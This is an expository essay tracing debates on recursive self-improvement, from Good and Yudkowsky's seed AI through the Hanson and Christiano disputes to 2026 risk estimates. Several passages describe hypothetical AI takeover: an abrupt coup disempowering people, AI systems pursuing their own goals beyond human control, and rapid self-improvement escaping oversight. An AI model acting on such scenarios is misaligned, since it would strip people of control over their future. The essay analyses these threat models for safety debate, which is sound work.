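# Will AI improve AI by doing ordinary research, or by one system rewriting itself?

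## What "AI improving AI" meant before 2022

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI improves AI, and the improved AI is then better at making further improvements. An intelligence explosion is a period in which this process raises AI capability very fast. Recursive self-improvement can mean either one AI redesigning itself or many AIs doing the research that human developers do today. In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two prominent researchers on the dangers of advanced AI, set out opposing views that depended partly on this distinction. Their dispute followed almost sixty years of earlier argument.

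### Good's argument

According to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, a paper by the British mathematician Irving John Good started this discussion. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints its central paragraph. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and that people would never need to invent anything again.

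The conclusion needs one more assumption. A machine might outperform every human designer and still produce a successor only slightly better than itself, which produces one better by even less, until the gains shrink to nothing. The philosopher David Chalmers later called the missing assumption the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Whether the thesis holds is a quantitative question, which Yudkowsky later compared to asking whether a pile of uranium will sustain a chain reaction.

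Good (1965) also left open who would do the designing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and other ultraintelligent machines to design its successors, on principles he declined to guess. When Yudkowsky retold the argument at a public debate in 2011, he added that the AI might simply reprogram parts of itself instead of designing another machine. He called an AI rewriting its own source code the purest and fastest form of an intelligence explosion.

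### Seed AI

Yudkowsky had been thinking about that form since the 1990s. He is a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep very capable AI from doing catastrophic harm. In *Re: seed AI*, a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (1999) took credit for the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. The definition presupposes that an AI's abilities sit in its source code, the text that programmers write and a computer carries out, where a good enough reader could find and improve them.

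Over the next few years Yudkowsky worked out how this might happen. He argued that human culture improves itself only weakly, because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to get but the brains doing the work stay much the same. In a seed AI, the improvements would change the system making them. At first, human programmers would supply nearly all the progress, and the AI would do about as much for its own code as an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster without changing what they do. Later the AI would make the same kinds of changes as its programmers, but fewer or worse ones. Past some further point, which Yudkowsky admitted nobody could locate, each round of improvements would reveal enough new ones for the AI to continue without people.

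Even the seed AI story included a long period in which people and machines shared the work. Its distinctive feature was the end of that period, when the system would take over its own improvement.

In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, and Rob Bensinger, who wrote its newsletter, explain why people expected AI to take this route. They recall that in 2003 deep learning, the method behind today's AI, did not work, and nothing else worked very well either. It was reasonable to guess that the field would stay stuck until somebody understood intelligence. That person could then write a small, clean program and leave it to do the hard work of improving itself. The programmer would have to know enough about how minds work to make the program small and intelligible, but would not necessarily have to code every ability by hand.

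The guess came with a view about how much was left to discover. In 2011 Yudkowsky put the number of further deep insights needed at about ten, "Definitely not one. Not a thousand," and probably not a hundred. He based the figure on what cognitive science had and had not explained, and conceded that this was one of his more intuitive arguments. If the figure was right, a small team might find the last few insights on its own, add them to what others had published, and build an AI able to reprogram itself. Yudkowsky called this "a brain in a box in a basement," a phrase he had borrowed. A commenter on Soares and Bensinger's post pointed out that the Singularity Institute once intended to build a seed AI itself.

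### The debate with Hanson

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated in a long series of blog posts whether a single project, starting small, could outpace the rest of the world combined. Yudkowsky thought it could, while Hanson thought it very unlikely, though he later granted that somebody should work on the possibility.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which improves a set of tools, uses the improved tools to improve them again, and keeps the results to itself until it can take over most industries. He expected investors to dismiss such a plan, but something close to it had been tried. In the 1960s the engineer Douglas Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that produced the mouse and a working hypertext system. The team lost most of its funding in the early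 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that a few big ideas, however good, can't replace the thousands of small insights that useful tools depend on, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

Yudkowsky answered that minds differ from tools. Chimpanzees and humans have almost the same brain areas, he argued, yet a modest change in the brain had produced a species that runs the planet. He also pointed out that AI projects at the time wrote their own code and took little from one another. This made them more like separate species than firms in a trading economy, so an advance in one would not automatically reach the others.

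Their dispute rested on a disagreement about what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky stressed its architecture, the basic design that lets it learn, while Hanson stressed its content, the mass of particular knowledge and routines it has picked up. Hanson compared minds to cities. He argued that New York has badly placed roads and subways, but a better-planned city in the desert would attract few of its people, because a city's strength comes mostly from the number of people there and the specific things they do. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, but Hanson did not think that was enough to overtake the world.

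Hanson and Yudkowsky argued a good deal about speed, but neither position depended on it. Hanson described Yudkowsky as predicting a takeover within about a week. Yudkowsky replied that an AI might need some years of development to reach the critical point, and that his argument would hold just as well if its rise after that took two years. Hanson had himself modelled an economy that runs on software copies of human brains, and found that it might double in size in months. That would be far faster than any growth on record, and it would not require a single winner.

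Neither man described how AI research then developed. Machine learning advanced much faster than efforts to copy brains, without anyone gaining the understanding of intelligence that seed AI required.

### How people build AI now

A modern AI model is a neural network, which uses a very large collection of numbers called weights to turn an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. A training program compares each prediction with the actual next word and adjusts all the weights to make the error slightly smaller, a procedure called gradient descent. After training on trillions of words, the model can write an essay or a computer program. Developers then train it further, partly on examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks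 and the training program strengthens whatever led to high scores. Engineers build a scaffold around the finished model, which is ordinary program code that gives the model tools, memory and instructions.

An AI model's abilities are in its weights, billions of numbers that training produces, that nobody writes by hand, and that people mostly can't read. The source code people can read is the training program's. An AI that studied this code in order to rewrite itself would learn how models are made but little about how its own mind works. To make a better model with the code, it would have to do roughly what its human developers do.

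AI research involves a lot of routine work. A researcher might suspect that a different arrangement of the network would learn more from the same text. To test this, the researcher writes the code, trains two small models, one with the change and one without, and compares their errors. Often the change makes no difference, or the difference disappears when the team repeats the test on a larger model. Changes that still help go into the next full training run, which can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Other staff gather training data, write tests of what the model can do, and track down faults that stop training runs.

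Research takes labour to produce ideas, code and analysis, and AI could in principle supply more of it. Experiments also need computing power, or compute, which extra researchers do not supply. Economists and AI researchers speak of a compute bottleneck when compute limits the speed of research however much labour there is. Researchers also distinguish between capabilities and alignment research. Capabilities research makes systems more able and alignment research tries to make them pursue what their developers intend, though the daily work is similar in both.

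### From the conversations of 2021 to June 2022

By the time deep learning was producing strong results, Christiano had taken over Hanson's side of the argument. He worked on alignment at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. His 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" revived some of Hanson's points and added new ones. "Takeoff" is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and "fast" and "slow" describe how long it takes.

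In late 2021 MIRI staff held a series of conversations, mostly in typed chat, with researchers who disagreed with them, including Christiano and Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI. MIRI then published the logs. Christiano and Yudkowsky argued chiefly about speed. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky doubted that there would be any such economic warning. Although Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff, he still put the chance of a fast one at about one in three.

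Ngo instead asked why Yudkowsky had spent so much time on recursive self-improvement, and whether that was a sign of poor reasoning about AI.

Three posts followed in June 2022. On 5 June Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a numbered list of reasons to expect that AI built by anything like current methods would kill everyone. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) Soares and Bensinger published their post on 12 June as a defence against Ngo's complaint and similar ones they had heard from people at OpenAI and at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. In MIRI's *July 2022 Newsletter*, Bensinger (2022) described it as a discussion of the institute's past writing on the subject. On 19 June Christiano answered "AGI Ruin" with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, and one of his listed disagreements concerned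 how AI would improve AI. Soares and Bensinger's post also applies to his objection, though they published it a week earlier and not in reply to him.

The vocabulary has not settled since. The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* uses "easy" for the case in which AIs replace human researchers and "hard" for an AI that changes its own design while keeping its memories and goals. One commenter objected that there is no sharp line between the two, since a coding model that writes much of the code for its own next version is already somewhere between them. In 2026, when the phrase became fashionable, the article *RSI Is the New AGI*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that many observers also distinguished agents that write code under the direction and judgment of engineers from agents that run the whole effort.

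Two pictures recur throughout the dispute. One is single-system self-improvement, which grew out of the idea of seed AI. In this picture, one AI becomes able to redesign itself largely without outside help. Each improvement helps it find the next, and it gets far ahead of everyone else.

Christiano pictured automated research labour, in which many AI systems do the coding, experiments and analysis of ordinary AI research, at first alongside human researchers and later in place of them. The systems get better at this work gradually, with no single threshold at which AI becomes able to improve AI. The whole change might still take only a few years.

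## Christiano's 2022 argument that AI will improve AI by ordinary research

Christiano's post of 19 June 2022 lists his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky, and the fourth disagreement is about self-improvement. He wrote that AI improving itself will most likely look like AI systems doing research and development the way people do. He saw no crucial threshold at which an AI becomes "smart enough to improve itself", because systems will get better at the work gradually. He thought Yudkowsky expected extremely fast self-improvement to come before AI could make superhuman contributions in other fields, and he called that expectation mostly unjustified.

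His fifteenth disagreement explains how such systems might come to carry out large projects. Training relies on many repeated attempts, so it works well for tasks that take minutes but badly for projects that take years, such as designing a new generation of AI. Christiano expected developers to train AI on smaller tasks with quick feedback and then combine the resulting abilities in large projects. Many people would work on these projects at first, and AI would gradually take over more of the work. In AI research, a model might learn to fix faults in code, then to run experiments designed by others, then to design small experiments itself. The project could produce a better system without any single system understanding the whole of its own design.

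Christiano mostly asserts these claims in the post. He gave his reasons in a long comment under Soares and Bensinger's post of 12 June, where he guessed that self-improvement made up about a quarter of his disagreement with MIRI. It mattered to him because it bore on "prosaic" alignment, research on aligning AI built by methods like today's. Yudkowsky and Soares saw little hope in that research. Christiano suspected they were assuming that a very different kind of self-improving system would replace such AI before the danger was real. If ordinary research continues until AI is very capable, alignment work on present systems is more likely to carry over, and AI might also speed up alignment research, as he argued in his seventh disagreement.

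### The steps of the argument

Christiano observed that improving AI is one of the many things people do. If AI becomes roughly as good as people in general, it should surpass them at improving AI at about the same time as at other work. He expected a wide spread around that time. He guessed that AI would probably surpass people at 15% to 60% of tasks before it surpassed them at AI research, though he called the range made up and gave even odds that the true share would fall inside it. Most of the range is below 50%, so if anything he expected AI to surpass people at AI research slightly earlier than at the typical task.

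AI research consists of many tasks, and AI will take over some of them before others while people keep adding value in the rest. Economists would call human and AI labour complements if more of one makes the other more useful. Christiano gave no formula, but simple arithmetic shows the effect. Suppose a project consists of tasks that people must finish one after another, and AI makes a share *f* of the work instantaneous while people do the remainder at their old speed. The project then runs 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. When AI does half the work, the project runs twice as fast, at 90% ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. The speed rises continuously, with no threshold at which self-improvement begins, but it rises very steeply as *f* approaches 1. Christiano likewise expected a continuous but still fairly rapid acceleration, taking years rather than decades.

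Christiano also argued that by the time AI can do astonishing things in other fields, AI research will be an extremely important industry. He expected it to take a large but not overwhelming share of AI labour, talented graduates and investors' money. He also expected the improvements that AI systems find to resemble the results of ordinary research, so firms will be able to share them as they share research today.

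Sharing results does more than any other step in Christiano's argument to rule out a single winner, because a gradual speed-up could still happen inside one company while the others made no progress. If results spread, a company with better automated researchers gets ahead for a while, until its competitors learn what it learned.

### The chain of steps he attributed to MIRI

Christiano contrasted his account with what, as far as he could tell, Yudkowsky and Soares believed. On this view, AI can do some things and not others, and it typically does what it can do much better, faster and more cheaply than people. An early system can improve some parts of its own design. Its progress is quick at first but dwindles because the system relies on other parts that humans designed and that it cannot improve. Later it can improve so many parts that the returns grow instead of shrinking. Progress then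 accelerates without further human effort, and takeoff is very fast compared with human research.

On this account, until that happens, people still do most research and the world looks much as it does now, so the alignment problem falls to today's humans. The system's improvements would also be so unlike modern research that one lab could not pass them to another as it can a new network design. A single innovation would be reasonably likely to push a system past the threshold.

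Christiano wrote the threshold as "k>1", a notation he took from Yudkowsky. Here *k* is the average number of further improvements that each improvement allows the AI to make. If *k* is one half, 100 improvements lead to 50 more, then 25, and the total never passes 200. If *k* is 2, the same 100 lead to 200 more, then 400, and the tenth round adds more than 100,000. This difference makes it natural to look for the moment when *k* passes 1.

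Christiano thought *k* would exceed 1 well before takeoff, while AI progress was still slow by human standards, though accelerating. The value of *k* does not show how long each round of improvement takes. If each doubling takes a year, a thousandfold increase takes ten years, but if each takes a day, it takes ten days. Another participant in the discussion observed that even very weak systems can have *k* above 1, so the interesting question is always how long a system takes to make a given kind of improvement. Christiano concluded that the pace of progress under human researchers was the natural basis for forecasting takeoff. He thought such forecasts left a reasonable chance of a takeoff that economists would call fast, but very little chance of one that took only weeks or that a small team brought about.

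Christiano's evidence in 2022 came mainly from AI that writes computer programs. These models learned to program in the same styles and with the same tools as people, and they seemed likely to reach human level in programming at about the same time as in other work. Yudkowsky had once argued that people are poor programmers for their level of intelligence because the brain has no "codic cortex", a region devoted to code as the visual cortex is devoted to sight. An AI with such a faculty could be far better at programming than at other things, and so unusually good at improving itself, but the models developers built had none. Christiano asked Soares why anyone should expect AI to be so good at advancing the field, compared with human researchers and engineers.

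The code models of 2022 resembled human programmers, which was fair evidence against the codic cortex. It was weaker evidence about the later stages, because those models wrote mediocre code and did not show how systems well above human level would work.

### The forecasts of 2022

Soares and Bensinger's post had urged critics to ask a theory's supporters what they predict before announcing that the theory has failed. Christiano took up the offer. He asked Soares and Yudkowsky for predictions about the next five years, a period that ends in mid-2027, and listed topics on which he would give numbers if they had a conflicting intuition. His own expectations were these:

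- AI that automates AI work will do programming, machine learning research or other tasks that people do. It will work in a relatively "dumb" way, trying many things and taking small steps, and will lean heavily on human oversight and on imitating humans. Very large searches will be the main thing that looks unhuman about it.
- The usefulness of AI will generally improve continuously. In typical cases that matter to the economy, many people will already be working on the problem, and the trend lines will be fairly smooth, without odd behaviour near a criticality threshold.
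- Once AI is doubling the pace of AI research and development, systems built in similar ways will be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, or more, to the rest of the economy. His median was about $1 trillion a year. Researchers will still be able to measure the pace of AI research by how quickly systems improve on standard benchmarks.
- Large labs will build the most powerful systems, with compute budgets of at least hundreds of millions of dollars and most likely more. New ideas about how to use large models may cut the compute needed for an impressive demonstration by a factor of 2 or perhaps 10, but not 100. Much of the profit will therefore go to firms that train large models or build large computing clusters.
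- AI progress will consist of larger networks, of data and training objectives that capture the desired abilities with less noise, of steady gains from better network designs and optimisation, and of cleverer ways to form trained models into teams. He was less sure of this, and gave perhaps a 50% chance that somebody he found reasonable would look back and agree that these accounted for a significant majority of the progress.

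The forecast about money bears most directly on his central claim. If AI excelled at AI research before anything else, it could double the pace of that research while earning very little elsewhere. If similar systems are already earning a trillion dollars a year by then, AI has become good at many things together. The forecast's condition may already have been met. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets a report by the evaluation organisation METR as evidence that capabilities progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace, plausibly because of AI.

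The other forecasts separate the two accounts less well. A budget of hundreds of millions of dollars rules out the brain in a box in a basement, but a company with that budget could still build one system that redesigns itself and outpaces every competitor. Smooth trends would count against a sudden threshold but would give little evidence about how many systems did the work. Christiano allowed that Soares and Yudkowsky might agree with everything on his list. In that case, he wrote, they should not later cite the events of those five years as support for their view over his.

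### Which steps are reasons and which are extrapolations

Nobody disputes that people improve AI and also do many other things. Christiano then infers that AI will overtake people at all of these things at about the same time, on the grounds that there is no reason to treat AI research as an exception. That is a sensible starting assumption, but one good reason to treat AI research differently would be enough to overturn it.

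Several things could favor automating AI research. It happens almost entirely on computers, and a program can score many of its results. The companies that build AI also know this work better than any other and badly want to automate it. Christiano has since made part of this case himself. Nichols (2026) reports, in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, that at a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 he compared machine learning with mathematics, where AI had just produced many new results. Machine learning is messier and more limited by compute, but automating it is a major goal of the leading companies and attracts far more investment.

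In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months, but to equal the best human experts in every field only later, by 2030. If Patel is right, "about the same time" was wrong for the most demanding work. It could still be right for work in general, because AI could overtake people at many ordinary tasks long before it equals the best expert in the last remaining field. In Patel's forecast, automated research still makes AI better, so the order of events could differ from what Christiano expected in 2022 without any single system rewriting itself.

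The step about complementary labour is economically sound as long as people do something that AI cannot. It stops applying once AI can do every part of the job, or finds a way to skip the parts that needed people. The formula above has no answer when *f* reaches 1, and something other than human labour, most obviously compute, then has to set the speed of progress. Complementarity is therefore a reason to expect smooth progress up to full automation, but not after it.

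A commenter in the 2022 discussion doubted that even the approach would be smooth. The commenter argued that an AI able to contribute to the best research on neural networks would have a similar grasp of neuroscience, chip design and neural network theory, and might make AI a hundred times more efficient by combining these fields. Christiano replied that before AI develops such things radically faster than people do, it will develop them slightly faster. He expected such designs to bring modest, hard-won gains, and did not think combining fields would bring an easy breakthrough. The commenter answered that as language models grow, their average error in predicting text falls steadily, but particular abilities can appear abruptly, so a model that learned to combine research from different fields might go straight from no useful ideas to five or more.

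Christiano extrapolates from the history of deep learning, in which most gains have been modest and hard-won. Another argument for his expectation is that a company's research output is the sum of thousands of different tasks, so the total can rise smoothly even when a model acquires single abilities in jumps. The commenter's scenario requires one ability that matters more than all the others combined.

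Another commenter recalled a reason Christiano had given for expecting smooth trends. In a competitive industry, many teams chase the same improvements, so few large ones are left for anyone to find all at once. On this view, AI's sudden rise to superhuman play in the board game Go was a poor guide because hardly anyone had been competing to build Go programs. But the commenter noted that firms compete over what they can sell, which might be a fairly shallow kind of ability. A deeper kind, worth little until it is nearly complete, could go almost unexplored until somebody made a large jump in it. The commenter found both smooth progress and a sudden jump plausible, even in a competitive industry.

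The clearest extrapolation in the argument is that firms will keep sharing their advances. Christiano was describing AI research in 2022, and a company can improve AI without showing others how. This step would fail if a company successfully kept its methods secret, or if its improvements worked only on its own models or chips.

By 2026 Christiano had come to see the spread of methods as a danger. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms for now, because such methods leak in normal business and thieves could quickly take them. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic and could have extracted most of the companies' algorithmic work. If a company later slowed down for safety, an adversary with the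 stolen methods could get ahead. Christiano thinks better security would take at least months, possibly six to twelve. His remarks support the 2022 claim that improvements spread, though partly because of theft, which has little to do with the nature of research. A company that secured its methods might keep a lead that Christiano's 2022 argument implied it would lose.

The estimate of "years" also came from a trend. In a December 2021 podcast interview with the researcher Daniel Filan, Christiano explained that the cost of getting an AI system to do a given piece of work tends to halve in about a year. This hardly matters while AI plays a small part in the economy, since running twice as many neural networks does not make self-driving cars much more valuable. Once AI can stand in for human researchers and workers, halving its cost is more like doubling the workforce. Christiano accepted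 that there would be bottlenecks but doubted they would be strong enough to prevent massive effects. His best guess was that AI would take one to five years to go from having doubled human productivity to having made human labour obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance of it taking about a month.

This reasoning is only about speed, since falling costs would benefit a single system that did all the work just as they would a large population of automated researchers. The estimate also assumes that costs will keep falling at roughly the historical rate, even though people and a growing supply of computing power produced that rate together.

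### What he expected to follow

Christiano thought AI could transform the world quickly and dangerously even if it improved through ordinary research. In his list of agreements with Yudkowsky, he wrote that there was a good chance of an AI catastrophe taking the form of an abrupt coup, in which AI systems permanently disempower people who have little opportunity to resist (agreement 7). He also wrote that most intellectuals wildly overestimate the time between AI having a large impact on the world and AI transforming it beyond recognition (agreement 8). He thought this would more likely take years than decades, with a real chance of months. He agreed that AI would eventually be wildly superhuman, probably with no strong technical obstacle near human level, and that its share of intellectual work could easily go from a tiny minority to a large majority in a few years (agreement 10).

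Christiano saw danger in many AI systems working side by side, even if no single one pulled ahead of the rest. He asked Filan's listeners to imagine a world with perhaps 10 billion people and 100 billion AI systems of human ability, where the AI systems do almost all the work that matters. If the systems' goals conflicted with people's, it would be as if every person had ten bad employees, some of them in charge of the armed forces. People might find out too late that they had nobody else to give the work to.

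Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026 and published his reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). He wrote that full automation of AI research could easily take from several months to several years. After that, better algorithms would directly increase the number and quality of the automated researchers available to find still better ones. He called the evidence very uncertain but thought this feedback might be strong enough to overcome both diminishing returns and compute bottlenecks. If so, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the almost ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He believed the result would be superintelligent AI. He put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three,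 and described these figures as subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model.

Two months later he sounded more alarmed. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he opened a series of three public lectures in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be about as effective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put that risk at "something like a coin flip" if development went on as fast as possible. The following week, speaking as a private citizen in an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano – We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government*, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He also gave perhaps a one-in-three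 chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down.

His timeline had changed greatly. In 2021 he had given a 5% to 10% chance that within ten years AI would be making most human work much faster and then taking over most jobs, and a 50% chance that this would happen within about forty years. According to Constantin, when asked what had changed his view, he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month, and to METR's work on Anthropic.

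Christiano's view of who will improve AI has hardly changed. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage of the interview in which he says his main short-term worry is that AI development is increasingly automated, and that this will rapidly raise the quality and quantity of labour going into AI research. Mowshowitz remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have outlined much the same world in 2016.

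However, the expected order of events is now closer to Yudkowsky's view. In 2022 Christiano expected AI research to be one of several large uses of AI, in an economy that AI was already changing in other ways. According to the September 2026 statement, superintelligence could follow within about six months of the full automation of AI research, which would leave very little time for other industries to change before then.

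## What MIRI writers replied

Soares answered Christiano's comment in the same discussion in June 2022. Yudkowsky had already argued over many of the same points with Christiano and Ngo in the chats of late 2021. Both Soares and Yudkowsky held that AI capability could rise suddenly for reasons that had little to do with self-improvement. Neither defended the forecast that a small AI would rewrite its own source code.

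### A conservative argument

Soares and Bensinger wrote their post of 12 June 2022, in Soares's voice, to explain why MIRI had once paid so much attention to recursive self-improvement. Soares thought seed AI was probably Yudkowsky's leading guess before deep learning worked, but he doubted that this explained what MIRI wrote around 2008. In his account, MIRI was answering opponents. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected computing power to keep growing at its old pace even after AI could contribute to AI research. Hanson, as Soares understood him, thought that human power lies in culture, so no superintelligence could outstrip the rest of humanity. Most other people ignored the subject, thought AI could never get far above human level, or expected economic growth to carry on as usual.

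Soares used self-improvement to argue for a lower bound on how capable AI will become. Anyone who thinks AI will stall near human level has to explain why an AI that can do research would not use that ability to make better AI. Soares cared most about the conclusion that "sufficiently smart AI will rapidly improve to heights that leave humans in the dust", and he thought it held whichever kind of AI came first. He called the argument conservative because AI might also surpass people by easier routes. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself board games, had already surpassed people in that small domain without redesigning itself.

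Soares also argued that AI could be dangerous without improving itself. The first general AI might have such a complicated and messy mind that it mastered other sciences, such as nanotechnology, well enough to kill everyone before it understood its own workings. He said the main lesson of the previous ten years was that people might blunder their way to very powerful AI that had done little to improve itself. He still saw a decent chance that the first general AI would gain a great deal from studying its own design, and he expected such a system to be even harder to align. He admitted that MIRI had been slow to see how far deep learning might go. He recalled that in January 2015 he put the chance that deep learning would lead all the way to AGI at between 10% and 40%.

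One commenter disputed the history. Around 2006, the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, said on its website that it was seeking money for a long-term project to create "recursively self-improving AI that displays true general cognition". In the 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky jokingly called the institute the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". The commenter concluded that MIRI had written about seed AI at least partly because it meant to build one, and that Soares and Bensinger had left out a highly relevant fact.

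The commenter was right about the plan. The argument for the lower bound doesn't depend on MIRI's plans, so this history doesn't undermine it. But the history does make Ngo's and Christiano's reading of MIRI look reasonable, since the institute had once based its own programme on the idea they were criticising.

Another commenter objected to the word "rapidly", because nobody had established that each gain in ability makes further gains easier to find. Even if it did, extra ability might bring diminishing gains in what an AI could do in the world, much as extra effort improves forecasts less and less in many fields. Given this objection, Soares's argument is a reason to think AI will go far beyond people, but it does not show how long that would take.

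### Soares's answer to Christiano

Christiano suspected that the disagreement was about more than a lower bound. He told Soares that MIRI seemed to believe the "normal, boring" world of gradual automation would not happen. Soares said he did believe this, but that his belief did not depend on self-improvement.

Soares reasoned from human evolution. Natural selection, a slow and ordinary process, pushed the ancestors of humans past some threshold. After that came a burst of improvement driven by neither natural selection nor people redesigning their own brains. Soares expected similar bursts in AI. Self-improvement would make such a burst bigger, but he thought it would be easier to start in a cleanly designed mind than in a huge opaque network, so it might not matter until the most dangerous period was over.

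He suggested that the rapid rise would begin either at the kind of threshold that humans crossed and chimpanzees did not, or when a particular AI could improve itself, whichever came first. In a very clean design, self-improvement might come first, but developers did not seem to be heading towards clean designs. His median guess was still that some self-modification would play a part. He also suspected that he or Yudkowsky, or both, had confused the two thresholds in earlier writing, and he apologised.

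With this answer, Soares gave up much of the view that Christiano had attributed to MIRI, in which takeoff begins when an AI can improve enough of its own parts. On Soares's account, human developers could push an AI over the threshold by ordinary training, and the AI would need no special talent for AI research. Christiano's question about why AI should be so good at improving AI was therefore no longer central to the dispute. He asked instead why Soares expected thresholds at all: whether anything in machine learning looked like one, whether there was a general argument for them, or whether the only basis was the comparison between chimpanzees and humans.

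Soares declined an invitation to make five-year forecasts. He preferred to guess how a system had performed after hearing a description from the people who had just trained it, because his expectations for the whole field were too spread out to be much use. Christiano complained that this meant nothing would count against Soares's view until the end of the world.

When pressed further, Soares said he was unsure how far language models could go, but he doubted they would reach fully automatic programming or engineering. He would be surprised if coding assistants improved smoothly until they could build something as complex as Twitter by themselves. He granted that he lost a little credit every day to Christiano, who predicted each small step with more confidence. Coding models have since improved a great deal, so this part of Soares's reply is the easiest to check against evidence. If they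 improve steadily until they can build something like Twitter by themselves, he was wrong about programming by his own account, though a threshold could still exist in some other kind of work.

### Reasons to expect thresholds

A commenter who shared Soares's view gave Christiano several reasons for it. Science often has moments when many things fall into place at once. An AI that could do real science could invent new technologies and open new fields, and opening a field is a step from nothing to something rather than a small improvement. One discovery can also lead to others. The commenter saw self-improvement as just one example of this, and a new scientific field that opened up several more would be another.

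The rest of the list concerned general intelligence. People did not evolve separate faculties for astrophysics, biotechnology, economics and topology, none of which existed when the human brain evolved. The same brain was good enough for all of them, and they all appeared within a few decades or centuries of each other. The commenter therefore expected AI to become good at many sciences at about the same time, crossing many thresholds together. The combined effect could be enormous even if no single threshold mattered much. They would be extremely surprised if a general method produced an AI as good as people at astrophysics but could not produce one as good at biochemistry.

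Generality is the more important point, because jumps in thousands of separate abilities can still add up to smooth progress unless one underlying ability produces them all.

However, an AI's abilities can be general before they are strong. Christiano's "Takeoff Speeds" had argued that developers would aim for generality early because it is so useful, and so would reach it while their systems were still poor at most things. Yudkowsky called this very plausible when he commented on the essay in a September 2021 exchange with Christiano. An AI that learns every science at once, but badly, and then improves at all of them together need not cause any sudden change.

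Yudkowsky doubted that general AI would stay weak for long, even if it started that way. He argued that developers could use a hundred times as much computing power on a promising result, and that an early general AI might start with skills that primates lacked when they first became generally intelligent, such as exact arithmetic and writing code. These are reasons to expect a short interval between weak and strong general AI, but neither shows that it would be too short for ordinary research to change much.

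How quickly the sciences appeared is also ambiguous evidence. They took a few centuries, which is almost no time in evolution but many generations of work for the people who built them.

### Humans and chimpanzees

The argument for thresholds relies heavily on a comparison between chimpanzees and humans, which Yudkowsky had already used against Hanson and developed further in the same commentary. He wrote that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but nowhere near 10% of the human impact on the world. Human brains evolved for tasks like chipping stone axes, carrying water and outwitting one another, but they can also design nuclear power plants. Natural selection works by adding genes, and it could not have added very many between the two species. Yudkowsky concluded that a small change in a mind's design can hugely increase the range of things it can do. If evolution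 produced such a change by chance, AI developers might too.

Christiano countered that evolution had not been selecting for anything like a scientist or an engineer. He argued that the traits evolution selects for change gradually, while other traits can change quickly along the way. AI developers select directly for usefulness, so he expected it to rise steadily. When the subject came up again in November 2021, he said that chimpanzees are bad at science and humans are good at it because "evolution was not selecting us to be good at science".

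Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance, because it offered a reason AI might develop differently from human intelligence but did not show how AI would develop. He argued that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a small evolutionary step had added a great deal of general ability, so such steps exist.

Yudkowsky is right that a large jump is possible, but Christiano's point is about when a developer would find it. If evolution had rewarded scientific ability from the start, it might have found the general design much earlier, in a far weaker brain, and improved it from there. We can't test this, because nobody can rerun evolution. Yudkowsky conceded that gradient descent seemed to follow a path somewhat closer to the one Christiano expected, because it learns vast numbers of shallow patterns and so covers many subjects without deep understanding. He added that developers might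 still come across something deeper.

In his November conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky used the analogy to explain how a powerful kind of AI might be neglected. He imagined general intelligence as a substance, G, that brains produce, and said that people needed a very large pile of it before they could travel faster than a cheetah. For most of history, an investor who cared only about speed would have funded better muscles and tendons and ignored the slow apes. Companies might similarly invest in profitable specialised AI until very late and overlook the line of work that leads to general AI. Yudkowsky said that if AI repeated human history exactly, it would become able to build more profitable robots about an hour before it could take over the world, but he did not give this as his median estimate.

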